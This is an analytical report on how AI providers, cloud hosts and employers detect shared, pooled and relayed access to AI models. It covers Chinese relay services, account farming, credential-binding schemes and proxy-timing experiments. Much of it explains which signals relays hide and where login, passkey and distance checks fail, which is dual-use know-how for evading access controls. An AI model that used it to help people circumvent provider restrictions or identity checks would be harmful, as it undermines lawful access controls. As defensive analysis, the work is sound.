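# Detecting shared and relayed access to AI models

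## Shared, pooled and remotely operated access

Companies that run large AI models control who may use them by issuing accounts, keys and logins, but people with valid access sometimes pass it on. A subscriber may lend out a password, a reseller may sell requests sent through accounts it has collected, or an employee may let someone in another country operate a company laptop. In each case, the login check succeeds because the system receives a genuine credential, which is anything it accepts as proof of authorisation, such as a password, API key, session token or hardware key. To detect the sharing, a defender has to infer from other evidence that someone other than the authorised holder is using the credential. AI companies, the cloud companies that host their models, and employers all try to do this, but they have quite different records to work with.

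### One request through a relay

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so some developers there buy credit from a relay, a server that takes requests from its own customers and sends them to a model provider under other accounts. Chinese developers call it a transfer station. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a server outside China forwards each request as if it had originated at the server and returns the answer. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

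The programmer's coding tool sends the code and the question to the relay, along with a key that the relay issued. According to *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), the relay's software takes a key from its stock for each request, forwards the request under that key, returns the response and deducts the cost from the customer's balance.

Anthropic's inference endpoint (the network address that receives requests and returns the model's answers) has now received a request with a valid key. Anthropic can see which account owns the key, which card paid for it, the relay's network address and the full text of the prompt. It cannot see the programmer's network address, the payment in yuan or the key that the relay issued, and it learns the programmer's name only if the name appears in the code. The relay operator has all of this information, including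 complete prompts and responses, which, as Qian points out, pass through the operator's server. The programmer cannot be sure that Claude answered, because an operator can quietly send the request to a cheaper model, in which case Anthropic has no record of it.

A minute later the programmer asks a follow-up question, and the relay picks a different key. Anthropic now has the two halves of the conversation under separate accounts, each of which also carries strangers' work. Switching accounts also raises customers' costs, as Qian mentions. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, and a conversation loses that discount when it moves to another account. A long stretch of identical code charged at full price under a second account might therefore point to a relay, although two colleagues working on the same project could produce the same pattern.

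### Three forms of passing access on

Credential sharing is the use of an account or key by anyone other than the person to whom the provider issued it. It ranges from passing a password around a small office to selling shared access commercially. Qian describes sellers who divide a single $200 subscription among several users and give each an hourly quota. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, reports on what a promoter called a rental service, in which both the customer and the person who had registered the account could use it. A real person in a permitted country opened the account and completed any identity check the provider required, so the registration was accurate but described only one of the users.

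An account pool is a set of accounts, run by one operator, that a relay spreads its traffic across. According to Lenhard, a typical pool has dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single address, with software that moves traffic off any account the provider flags. A pool can sell access wholesale to a separate relay business that resells it to customers, but many operators run both. Some of this access comes from consumer applications built on a model, so a provider that traces odd traffic to its source may find an innocent software company whose product someone else is exploiting.

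In remote operation, a person controls an authorised computer from somewhere else. For example, an employer sends a laptop to a new employee's address, where it stays on the home internet connection while another person views its screen and uses its keyboard remotely. No password or key has to leave the machine. The employer's systems detect the right device, a genuine key inside it and a network address that fits the employee's file. Remote operation matters most where an organisation admits only devices it trusts, which tends to be where it keeps what it most wants to protect.

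### Endpoints and weights

Shared, pooled or remotely operated access can give holders either an endpoint, where they send requests and get answers, or the model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". About a day later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company had shut off both models for all customers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing Rozenshtein's argument, explains that the ban became total because Anthropic could not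 verify its users' nationality at scale. Anthropic could shut off the models quickly, but it did not know who was behind each account, which is the same information that shared and relayed access hides from a provider.

A developer cannot cut off access to a copy of the weights. The copy runs on somebody else's machines and sends nothing back, so the developer has no account to close and can't examine telemetry (the records a provider keeps of logins, requests, payments and connections).

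Distillation, which falls between the two, means sending prompts to a capable model and training another model on its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists ordinary uses. Black Forest Labs distilled its own image model into smaller versions, and OpenAI has sold customers tools for distillation. The dispute concerns competitors who distill a model without permission. They don't need access to its weights, only a large number of answers, which they can get through a relay. Closing the accounts stops the collection, but the competitors keep the answers they already have, so a detector that takes three months may be too late even if its result is correct.

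### What each party can observe

CNAS sorts the available evidence into four categories: what the requester asks for, who they claim to be, where the request comes from, and how they behave over time. A finer list is more useful for judging particular detection methods. The right-hand column below assumes a relay that forwards each prompt unaltered.

| Signal | What the provider can record | What it reveals about a relay's customer |
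|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, email address, age of the account, result of any identity check | Nothing; these details describe whoever registered it |
| Key | Which key accompanied each request | Nothing directly; one key may carry many people's requests |
| Network address | Approximate location, and whether the address belongs to a home, an office or a data centre | Nothing; the address is the relay's |
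| Encrypted-connection fingerprint | The set of encryption options a program offers when it opens a secure connection, which differs from program to program | Usually nothing; the relay's software opens the connection |
| Client software | The program's name and version, and other labels it attaches | Whatever the relay passes on |
| Payment | Card, billing address, disputed charges | Nothing; the card belongs to the operator or a supplier |
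| Timing | Hours of activity, volume, gaps between requests | A good deal, though mixed with other customers' activity |
| Prompt content | The text of the request and of the answer | Often a great deal |

A relay thus replaces most of the evidence about a customer's identity and connection with its own, but passes on the timing and content of requests. The relay's own evidence can still link accounts to one another, even when it reveals nothing about the customer. Twenty accounts that share a payment card, for example, are probably related. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing among the evidence the company used to connect accounts to particular Chinese laboratories. It also describes a proxy network that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which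 makes an account's overall pattern harder to interpret.

Labels from client software need careful interpretation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, attaches its version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation to its requests, and can also attach identifiers for the software agents at work. Anthropic's guide for companies that route this traffic through their own servers warns that an agent's identifier does not represent a person or a device. The guide also allows those servers to withhold most of the request headers, so a request without the usual labels may have come through a relay or through the servers of a company such as a bank.

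When a cloud company hosts a model, it receives customers' requests in place of the model's developer. For example, requests to Claude through Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), go to Amazon. CNAS says Amazon then has nearly complete visibility into this use, while Anthropic may have little or none. Amazon also promises customers that it will not share their prompts or the answers with model developers. An operator who spreads requests across OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's therefore shows each company only part of the activity, and privacy promises and legal limits make it hard for the companies to combine their records.

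An employer sees far less of the provider's traffic than the provider does, but far more of the user's machine. It can log which programs run on a company laptop, what devices someone plugs into it, when it is active and which internal systems it reaches. It also knows where it sent the laptop and whom it interviewed. If staff reach a model through a company server, the provider may see only the company, while the employer can tell which employee's login made each request. However, neither the login nor the employer's other records identify the person typing.

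Outside researchers have no access to private logs. They can scan the internet for relay servers, and *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports one such count. They can also read the forums where operators discuss their work, which is how Lenhard began, or buy access and test the responses. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began by searching published research code for the addresses of unofficial resellers. These methods show how sellers present their services and what they deliver, but not which accounts a relay uses or how many people share each account.

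### Legitimate users who look the same

Many companies put a gateway between their staff and a model provider so that one department can manage keys and monitor spending. The provider then receives many people's requests from one address, perhaps under one key. Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined ran on one of two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which companies also use to manage their own accounts. In his view, operators act illegitimately when they load the software with stolen, leaked or pooled keys and resell the access against the provider's terms. A provider cannot tell from a single request whether this is happening.

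Licensed aggregators are a harder case because they resell openly. OpenRouter offers one endpoint through which customers reach models from many providers. Qian concedes that a transfer station looks functionally identical, but the two differ in their contracts. Zhang and colleagues turned this distinction into a working test for what they call shadow APIs. A service counted as one if it provided access in restricted regions, sold that access on its own credentials or credits, and did not publish how requests reached the model. They excluded OpenRouter, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and private gateways that use the customer's own key.

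That test works well for a researcher reading a website, but a provider looking at traffic has less evidence because, as CNAS notes, aggregators too can present their own credentials in place of their customers'. The paperwork may not settle the question either. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes a Russian market in which legal aggregators buy through their own companies abroad and compete with sellers who run farms of accounts. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers set up shell companies to sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. The claim is third-hand (a Korean newspaper citing The Information, an American technology outlet), but if it is right, some relays are, on paper, ordinary business customers.

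Other users can resemble shared or relayed access only because of their location or network. A university or office tower can route thousands of users through one address. A consultant's account may appear in London on Monday and Bangkok on Wednesday because the consultant flew there. Many firms routinely use virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so a location check shows the server's country. Qian, a researcher affiliated with an Oxford policy group, mentions that she has used Claude from mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering an identity check. Her use may breach the regional rule, but nothing about it suggests a reseller is involved.

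The number of accounts can also overstate the number of users. Cheng interviewed a software entrepreneur who usually needs the allowance of six or seven Claude subscriptions for his own work. The provider sees these subscriptions as a cluster of linked accounts.

A false positive, where a detector flags a legitimate user or session, is therefore a serious mistake here. If a provider wrongly bans a company gateway, it stops work for everyone behind it rather than angering a single subscriber.

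### Why organisations care

Regional bans are the most visible reason for shared and relayed access. Anthropic excludes users in China and, Qian reports, has since September 2025 also refused any entity more than half owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that entity operates. A network address does not show who owns the entity using it. Resellers work quite openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of one Beijing office building who forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

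Providers also lose money. A flat-rate subscription is priced for one person, and its full allowance would cost far more if each request were billed separately, so a reseller who keeps it in use around the clock profits from the difference. Free trial credits, stolen cards and disputed charges add to the losses. Other businesses can lose money too. Relays can send traffic through a shop's badly protected support chatbot and leave the shop to pay, which is why the software developer Willison (2026) wants providers to offer strict spending caps on every key.

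Safety staff worry about being able to trace misuse. Suspending an account is not a meaningful penalty for someone who misuses a model through a relay, because the account belongs to someone else, and Qian says that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. She adds that a harmful project split across many accounts is much harder to detect than bulk spam, even with tools that look for patterns across accounts.

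She also doubts that tighter checks alone will help. She argues that each new barrier has created a business that supplies the missing phone number, document or face, and that most relay customers are ordinary developers, students and hobbyists who want a better or cheaper tool. The objection is serious. The recruits in Indonesia whom Cheng interviewed earned a dollar or two for opening an account or passing an identity check, and their names stay on accounts that strangers use. But the objection applies more to checks at sign-up than to monitoring how an account behaves afterwards, which requires nothing from such recruits.

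Distillation and weight theft give others the model's abilities, so fewer missed detections are tolerable. A provider that misses a small relay for a month can still close its accounts in the second month, but if a laboratory misses the one session in which a remote operator copies the weights, closing the account afterwards does not remove the copy.

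## What a login or a trusted device can prove

A successful login check proves that a machine able to use the right secret took part in the exchange. It does not prove who was using that machine or whether the request started there.

*Security of Distance-Bounding* (Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, 2017) retells a chess puzzle that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. A player challenges two grandmasters to games by post and forwards each one's moves to the other. The player wins one game or draws both. Each grandmaster receives genuine grandmaster moves, so neither can discover the trick by studying them. A relay defeats a login protocol in the same way, however strong the protocol's cryptography, because the person in the middle forwards messages without changing or even understanding them.

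Engineers built most login security to stop thieves, who use a credential against its owner's wishes. Account lenders and relay operators pose a different problem because they hold the credential and want to let outsiders in.

### Credentials that anyone can copy

A bearer credential, such as a typical API key, works for anyone who has a copy of it. The key is a long random string that a program attaches to each request. The provider looks up the string and charges the account it belongs to. The program doesn't sign the requests, so one from a stranger with the key looks the same as one from its owner. A stolen key keeps working until someone revokes it.

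In a 2026 post on fraudulent sign-ups, Okta, which sells login software, calls static API keys the currency of the grey market and recommends replacing them with short-lived tokens. A program gets a token by sending an ID and a secret to a login server, and the token permits only certain actions. If the token lasts an hour, a thief who finds it in a log file has at most an hour to use it.

The program still has to store the secret it exchanges for tokens, and anyone with a copy of that secret can request new tokens. Lending the secret gives the same access as lending an API key. The provider gets a record of each renewal, which may show two distant machines using one secret, but a relay that renews from a single server leaves no such trace.

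### Tokens tied to a private key

A login is harder to copy if the program has to sign data with a private key. The program gives the server a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Someone who records the signatures cannot make new ones without the private key.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes one such scheme. When a program asks for a token, it sends its public key and a signed proof that it holds the matching private key. The login server ties the token to that public key. With every later request, the program sends a new signed proof that covers the type of request, the address it is going to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short digest) of the token. The receiving server checks that the proof was signed with the private key matching the public key tied to the token, so a thief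 who has only the token fails the check.

The proof does not cover the body of the request, which would contain the prompt. Also signing the prompt would prevent someone from altering it on the way, but a relay's machine could sign a customer's prompt as easily as one from the machine's owner.

A server can also require the program to include a nonce, an unpredictable value, in the proof. This prevents malicious code inside the program from signing proofs dated in the future and sending them elsewhere for later use, because the private key has to be available when the request is made. Code running inside the program can still obtain signatures, and Fett and colleagues see "most likely no feasible defense" against that at this layer.

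Mutual TLS does a similar job while the encrypted connection is opening. The client signs a digest of the opening messages with a private key, and the server checks the signature against the client's certificate. A login server can tie a token to that certificate, so the token works only over connections opened with the same key. The method suits traffic between company servers, but Fett and colleagues mention that it gives people a poor experience in browsers.

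Neither scheme requires the private key to be in special hardware. If the key is in an ordinary file, its owner can copy the file and the token together. *The Token Binding Protocol Version 1.0* (Popov, 2018), which specifies a related scheme, warns that a client can deliberately export the token with its private key, or keep the key and sign on behalf of another client. In a July 2017 email to the protocol's working group, a reviewer objected to calling such collusion a "property" of the protocol and preferred "limitation" or "deficiency". The reviewer also wanted the warning to appear in a companion document, because its readers might never open the protocol specification.

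The key in a device-bound credential cannot leave one piece of hardware, so nobody can export it. The device can still sign for somebody else, which is enough for a relay to work.

Browsers have recently begun to use such keys for logged-in sessions. A website normally remembers a login through a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. An attacker who steals the cookie with malware can continue the session on another machine. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard, pairs a short-lived cookie with a private key. When the cookie expires, the browser must use the key to sign a challenge from the site before it gets a new one. Google made this available to Windows users of Chrome 146 in April 2026 (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, 2026). Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials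 lands in Chrome on macOS*, reports that it has since reached Macs and that a stolen cookie now stops working almost immediately after it leaves the device.

The draft also lists what the scheme is not meant to do. Any program running as the user can probably still obtain signatures, and the site gets no guarantee about which device it is dealing with or what state that device is in. A site can be certain that the key is safe from copying only if the device had not been tampered with when the session was registered. That is a reasonable assumption about a theft victim's device, but not about the device of someone who intends to share the account, because that person controls it from the start.

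Some sites accept logins from another company, such as "sign in with Google". Malware that briefly controls a logged-in computer could use that login to start a session at such a site with the malware's own key. The draft therefore lets the site require the key already registered with the company that provided the login.

Chrome's hardware-bound session protection uses a separate key for each session, and the browser sends no lasting device identifier, according to CyberInsider's *Chrome rolls out hardware bound session protection to combat infostealer malware*. This protects privacy by stopping sites from tracking people from one session to the next, but it also means that if someone opens twenty accounts on one laptop, the provider receives twenty unrelated keys.

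### Passkeys and attestation

A passkey replaces a password with a key pair for one website. At sign-in, the site sends a fresh challenge, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the site's identity. Passkeys stop phishing because the real site rejects a signature made for a fake one. A thief who breaks into the site's database finds only public keys.

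A hardware-bound passkey stays inside one security key, phone or computer. A password manager copies a synced passkey in encrypted form to the owner's other devices, and some managers let the owner share it with other people. This helps families and people who lose their phones, but it also lets the owner lend the credential itself.

Both types protect only sign-in. W3C describes WebAuthn, the standard that passkeys use, as a way to sign in securely, and device-bound sessions as protection for the session after sign-in. A user who signs in with a passkey may then receive an ordinary cookie or create an API key, and either one works without the passkey.

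Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which device or software is running. For example, a company laptop may contain a security chip with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The chip signs a fresh value from the company's server along with measurements of the software that started the machine. The server can reject a home computer misidentified as a company laptop, or a company laptop with altered startup software. Employers can require attestation because they choose the laptops. It is harder for a provider that sells API access to do so, because its customers choose which servers they send requests from.

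A trusted device's statement describes the machine, not the person using it. An approved laptop produces the same statement on its owner's desk as in a laptop farm, where someone keeps company laptops running for workers in another country.

| Credential or check | What the client or device signs | Theft it stops | What it leaves open when the holder cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Nothing | None | Credential sharing, relays and remote operation |
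| Short-lived token | Nothing | Use of a copied token after it expires | All three, if the holder passes on the secret or keeps renewing |
| DPoP token | Request type, address, time, identifier and token hash | Use of the token without its private key | All three with a key in a file; relays and remote operation with a key in hardware |
| Mutual TLS | A digest of the connection's opening messages | Use of the certificate or a bound token without the private key | The same as DPoP |
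| Device-bound session | A challenge at each renewal | Continued use of a stolen cookie on another machine | Relays, remote operation and several people using one machine |
| Hardware-bound passkey | A sign-in challenge and the site's identity | Phishing, and theft of the key by copying | All three after sign-in, unless something else protects the session |
| Synced passkey | The same | Phishing | All three, including sharing of the passkey where the manager allows it |
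| Device attestation | A fresh value and facts about the device or its software | Imitation of an approved device | Remote operation, several people using one machine, and relays through an approved machine |

### Measuring how far away a machine is

If a relay passes every check on the content of messages, a defender can try to detect the delay it adds. The idea came from research on door and payment cards. A contactless card opens a door by answering a challenge from the reader, and two people with radio equipment can forward the challenge to a card in somebody's pocket elsewhere. Avoine and colleagues cite one demonstration that relayed a card's answers over 50 metres and another that used a similar method against Britain's chip-and-PIN payment system.

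Distance bounding is the use of response times to set a limit on how far away the responding device can be. The verifier, which is the party doing the checking, sends a challenge and measures the time *t* until the answer comes back. The signal has to travel there and back, and the device needs some time to work out its answer. If nothing on the route can travel faster than *v*, the distance *d* satisfies

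*d* ≤ *v* (*t* − *t*<sub>processing</sub>) / 2

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, give the formula as an equation, with the speed of light for *v*. They credit the first distance-bounding protocol to Brands and Chaum. In that protocol, the verifier and the card each choose a random string of *n* bits. The verifier sends its bits one at a time, and the card immediately answers each with one of its own. The verifier times each exchange. The card then signs both strings.

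The signature shows that the real card took part, and that it received each challenge before it replied. An attacker who wants the card's replies early has to guess the verifier's bits. The chance of guessing all *n* bits is 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Hancke and Kuhn designed a version for very cheap cards in which an attacker has a three-quarters chance of getting each bit right, so it needs more rounds. After 80 rounds, the attacker's chance of success is about one in ten billion.

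The protocols send single bits because a dishonest device could start preparing its answer to a longer message before the whole message arrives. They also need a very predictable processing time. Avoine and colleagues give the example of a card that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a signature. If that time varies by 0.1 percent, the uncertainty is 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the measurement would be useless for checking that the card is near a door.

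An AI provider would need to time machines over the internet, where routers, encryption software and busy processors all add delays, but it can still get a rough limit on how far away a machine is. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Suppose a server in Frankfurt sends a challenge and gets a correctly signed answer after 30 milliseconds. If the provider cautiously assumes that processing took no time, the signal can have travelled at most 6,000 kilometres there and back, so the machine that answered is within 3,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. If the provider knew that the machine needed at least 10 milliseconds to sign, the limit would drop to 2,000 kilometres.

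Part of the route may use radio instead of fibre, though. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, so the same 30 milliseconds allows 4,500 kilometres. A provider that wants a guaranteed maximum distance has to use the larger figure. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area, because the machine must be within the distance limit for each server.

A slow answer proves very little, because it may come from the other side of the world or from a congested network nearby. A geostationary satellite link also adds about half a second to every round trip, wherever the customer lives. If a provider refused every machine that could not answer within 30 milliseconds, it would turn away many legitimate users.

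The fast answer in the example also does not show where the person is. The machine near Frankfurt can sign the challenge by itself while the person who wrote the prompt is in Shanghai. The provider has correctly located a relay server or an authorised laptop, but the measurement began after the customer's prompt had reached that machine.

In a related type of collusion, which cryptographers call terrorist fraud, an authorised holder who is far away helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass as the holder, without sharing the secret key. Hancke and Kuhn say that their protocol assumes this will not happen, and that Brands and Chaum's does not prevent it. Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-bounding proof of knowledge protocols to avoid terrorist fraud attacks*, proposed an extension to stop it. Boureanu and Vaudenay, in *Optimal Proximity Proofs*, could later name only two protocols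 that resisted terrorist fraud as well as relays by outsiders and holders who lie about their own distance. The usual defence is to design the exchange so that any help good enough to fool the verifier also reveals the long-term secret, which would give the accomplice permanent access.

This defence does not work against relayed access to a model, because the positions are reversed, with the authorised machine near the endpoint and the outsider far away. The measurement locates the key correctly, so even a protocol that prevents terrorist fraud would not reject the connection.

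### Making a credential costly to lend

Another approach is to discourage people from lending their credentials without making it impossible. *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes credentials that let people prove they are authorised without revealing their names. Anonymity makes lending harder to detect, so the system needed some other way to discourage it.

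In the conference version of their paper, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya describe an older method, which ties the credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account. Anyone who lends the credential then also gives the borrower access to the account. Not everyone has a suitable outside key, so the paper adds a method called all-or-nothing non-transferability. If a user shares one credential, the borrower can use all of that user's other credentials in the system and in effect takes over the user's identity.

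They do this with circular encryption. Roughly, the user encrypts each secret under another, in a loop, and makes the encrypted copies available. Someone who learns one secret can then decrypt all the others. The two methods are independent, and a system can use both.

The deterrent works best on people with something to lose. An engineer whose work login also opened her payroll account and medical records would hesitate to lend it to a friend. It has less effect on people who register accounts for money. Lysyanskaya and colleagues, whose similar design ties credentials to a master secret key, mention the risk of users who have "nothing to lose in the outside world". The recruits in Indonesia whom Cheng interviewed come close to that description, at least if their only credential in the system is the account they were paid to open. Honest users also face more risk, because a thief who steals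 one of their credentials gets the rest.

The method fails for a different reason when the holder runs the relay. Every version penalizes the holder for sharing a secret, but a relay operator shares none, so the customers never learn anything that would give them access to the operator's bank account or other credentials. Popov's second form of collusion, in which one client signs on behalf of another, also involves no transfer of a secret.

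All-or-nothing credentials could still deter people who sell ready-made accounts to pool operators. These sellers do hand over a secret, and might refuse if it also gave the buyer access to their other online accounts. Companies would have to agree to tie AI subscriptions to something that valuable, and many customers would reasonably object.

### Can passkeys stop the farming of accounts?

Okta makes a much stronger claim for passkeys, describing them as hardware-bound credentials "that cannot be farmed, shared, or bulk-provisioned". It recommends that AI providers require a passkey at sign-up, which it believes would make the automated abuse behind cheap relays too expensive to sustain.

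Between June 2023 and July 2026, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses at one AI video company that offered free trials. That is about 420 attempts per address, and Okta attributes them to bots. A bot that only has to fill in a form with a disposable email address costs very little to run, and requiring a passkey would raise the cost of each account. Okta says it has not yet seen a passkey used in any sign-up fraud it tracks.

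That last observation is weak evidence. Fraudsters have little reason to deal with passkeys while other services let them register without one, so their absence today does not show what would happen if every provider required passkeys. Okta also sells the product it recommends and offers no independent test of the claim.

Okta's claim that passkeys cannot be shared is the weakest part of its description. It is true only of hardware-bound passkeys, and a website that accepts passkeys without attestation has no proof that a given one is in hardware. Even the holder of a hardware-bound passkey can log in and let others use the account. Okta's main example is Poison Claude, a relay with its own pool of accounts. Okta found a count of 881 users on a page the operators had left exposed. Even if every account in the pool had required a hardware passkey, none of those users would have needed one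 to use the relay.

Whether passkeys prevent account farming depends on who creates the accounts. Okta concedes that a passkey will not stop a determined human from creating an account, and resellers already pay people to do it. Poison Claude said that it relied on free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gave to new cloud accounts, and that it charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price. At those rates, $100 of credit brings in $5 to $15, which is more than the dollar or two that Cheng's recruits earned. The comparison is rough because the recruits were registering with a different company and the operator has other expenses, but it suggests that the business might stay profitable even if it paid people to create passkeys.

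The claim is most plausible for "bulk-provisioned" accounts. If a provider requires attested hardware and can limit how many accounts each device opens, a farm has to keep buying devices. Enforcing that limit is difficult, because the passkey standard deliberately gives each account its own key and makes it hard for a site to tell that two keys come from one device. Large grants also weaken the claim, because obtaining one takes very few logins. Another reseller in Okta's post claimed to use credits meant for start-ups, which at Google can reach $350,000, the value of 3,500 free trials at $100 each.

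Okta's claim is more plausible if limited to automated sign-ups, which a passkey requirement would probably reduce. The requirement would do little about accounts that people open by hand and then share.

### When the holder is willing

Hardware keys do limit how a willing holder can share access. Someone who lends an API key loses control of how many copies exist, but if a key cannot leave its chip, every login or renewal has to go through a machine that the holder keeps running. The provider can limit what that key does and needs to revoke it only once. W3C makes a similar point about malware. If it cannot carry the session away, it has to act on the victim's own device, where it is easier to detect. Employers benefit most because they can monitor their own laptops.

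However, the signatures are poor evidence of guilt. Popov warns that malware inside a browser can use a bound token in ways the server may be unable to detect. A person who rents out a computer and a person whose computer is infected may therefore send the provider identical signatures, and banning both would punish the malware's victim.

Providers could ask for a fingerprint or PIN more often, so that a relay would need somebody at the machine all day. But a holder who is willing to help could still approve a stranger's request, because the device checks the fingerprint itself and sends the site only a signed confirmation that the check succeeded. Frequent prompts would also break legitimate software that calls a model overnight with nobody present. W3C declined to build its session scheme on passkeys partly because they require a deliberate action from the user, while a session key has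 to work silently.

Even with better hardware, a login or trusted device could not prove whom a request is for. If an engineer asks Claude a question on Monday and types the same question on Tuesday for a friend in an excluded country, the endpoint receives the same text from the same machine, signed with the same key. Only the time differs, so no check on the second request alone can reveal the friend's involvement.

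A relay repeats this for many customers, and their combined use leaves traces. Forty people sharing one account are likely to ask unrelated questions, perhaps in several languages and at hours when a single user would be asleep, and no signature covers those patterns.

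## Experiments on detecting proxies from network traffic

A proxy is a machine that passes traffic between a user and a server, so the server sees the proxy's network address instead of the user's. Connections through a proxy often behave differently from direct ones, so a provider can look for them before reading any prompts. Researchers have measured how reliably a server can detect proxies. Their best results depend on the proxy forwarding the user's encrypted data without decrypting it, but relays that resell AI access decrypt the data first.

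### Two round trips on one connection

A program opens a secure connection in two steps. It first connects using TCP, the protocol that delivers data and acknowledges its arrival. During this step, the server sends a greeting and waits for a confirmation. The program and server then set up encryption inside the TCP connection using TLS, and the server sends its part of the exchange and waits for a reply. The server can time both replies.

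On a direct connection, the user's machine sends both the TCP reply and the TLS reply, so they take about the same time. Many proxies end the user's TCP connection and open a second one to the server, but pass the TLS messages through. The TCP reply then comes from the proxy, but the TLS reply still has to come from the user's machine. If the TCP reply arrives after 12 milliseconds and the TLS reply after 190, the gap of 178 milliseconds is roughly the round-trip time between the proxy and the user. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb that internet traffic covers distance at four ninths of the speed of light, which would put this user about 12,000 kilometres from the proxy.

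This comparison, called a cross-layer timing test, handles slow networks better than distance bounding because a poor home connection delays both replies, so the gap between them stays small.

VPNs need a different comparison because they usually leave the user's TCP connection intact, so both replies come from the user's machine. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also ping the traffic's source address, and a VPN server usually answers the ping itself. If the address doesn't answer, they send probes inside the open connection and time the replies from machines along the route.

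The table shows idealised reply times in milliseconds for a user 190 milliseconds from the server. Where there is a machine in the middle, it is 12 milliseconds from the server.

| Arrangement | Ping | TCP | TLS | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | 190 | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| VPN | 12 | 190 | 190 | 178 |
| Proxy that forwards TLS | 12 | 12 | 190 | 178 |
| Relay that sends a new request | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
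| Remotely operated laptop | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

### How well the tests worked

The largest experiment to take measurements at the destination server was on residential proxies, services that send traffic through home internet connections so it appears to come from ordinary households. From January to May 2022, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues ran 22 cloud machines in ten countries for *BADPASS*. The machines requested web pages from one another, both directly and through four commercial proxy services. The receiving machine flagged any connection whose TLS reply took over 50 milliseconds longer than its TCP reply. The method needs no software on the user's machine and no change to the server's software.

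Ramesh and colleagues applied the same threshold to more varied connections. They ran 891 tests themselves, mostly through ten commercial VPN services, and collected 283 more from volunteers in 37 countries. Their server sent 100 timed messages to the user's browser. Each contained an unpredictable value that the browser had to return, so a dishonest user could not answer early.

In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the sizes and timing of the first 20 packets of each connection. They took proxied traffic from Bright Data, which they describe as the largest residential proxy service, and generated direct traffic with a scripted browser on a simulated Android phone.

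In *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*, Xue, Stanley and colleagues studied proxy detection from the position of a government censor who watches the network between a user and a proxy abroad. The censor sees the proxy's acknowledgements arrive quickly and the website's answers arrive later. The researchers wanted to warn developers of tools for getting past censorship, who are among the people a better proxy detector could harm.

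| Experiment | Where it measures | Test sample | Proxied connections missed | Direct connections wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiapponi and colleagues | Destination server | 92.7 million connections | 1.93% | 0.04% |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Destination server | 964 proxied and 210 direct measurements | 14.1% | 0.95% |
| Ali and colleagues | Destination server | 328 proxied and 2,000 direct connections | 1.85% | 0.2% |
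| Xue and colleagues | Between user and proxy | Visits to 5,000 popular sites, and 102 million connections from an internet provider's customers | About 80% | 1% |

The 0.04 percent figure is probably too low for ordinary users. Chiapponi and colleagues chose 50 milliseconds after trying other values, and all their direct connections came from cloud machines, which tend to have steadier links than mobile phones. Ramesh and colleagues included home and mobile networks, but their false positive rate is based on only 2 errors in 210 measurements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.4 percent.

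Ramesh and colleagues report a miss rate of 2.9 percent, much lower than the one in the table, because they exclude VPN servers within 650 miles of the user, servers with false advertised locations and a mislabelled test. These exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to catch people pretending to be on another continent. But among the volunteers, the test missed 44 of 122 VPN connections, mostly because the server was nearby. A company restricting access by country could not ignore those cases, since a user and a proxy can be close together but in different countries.

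Residential proxies were easier to detect over short distances. Chiapponi and colleagues tested pairs of machines in places where a service had many home devices, such as a pair in Virginia, and missed only 0.78 percent of the proxied connections. This is probably because these services send traffic through at least one of their own servers before it reaches the home device, which adds delay.

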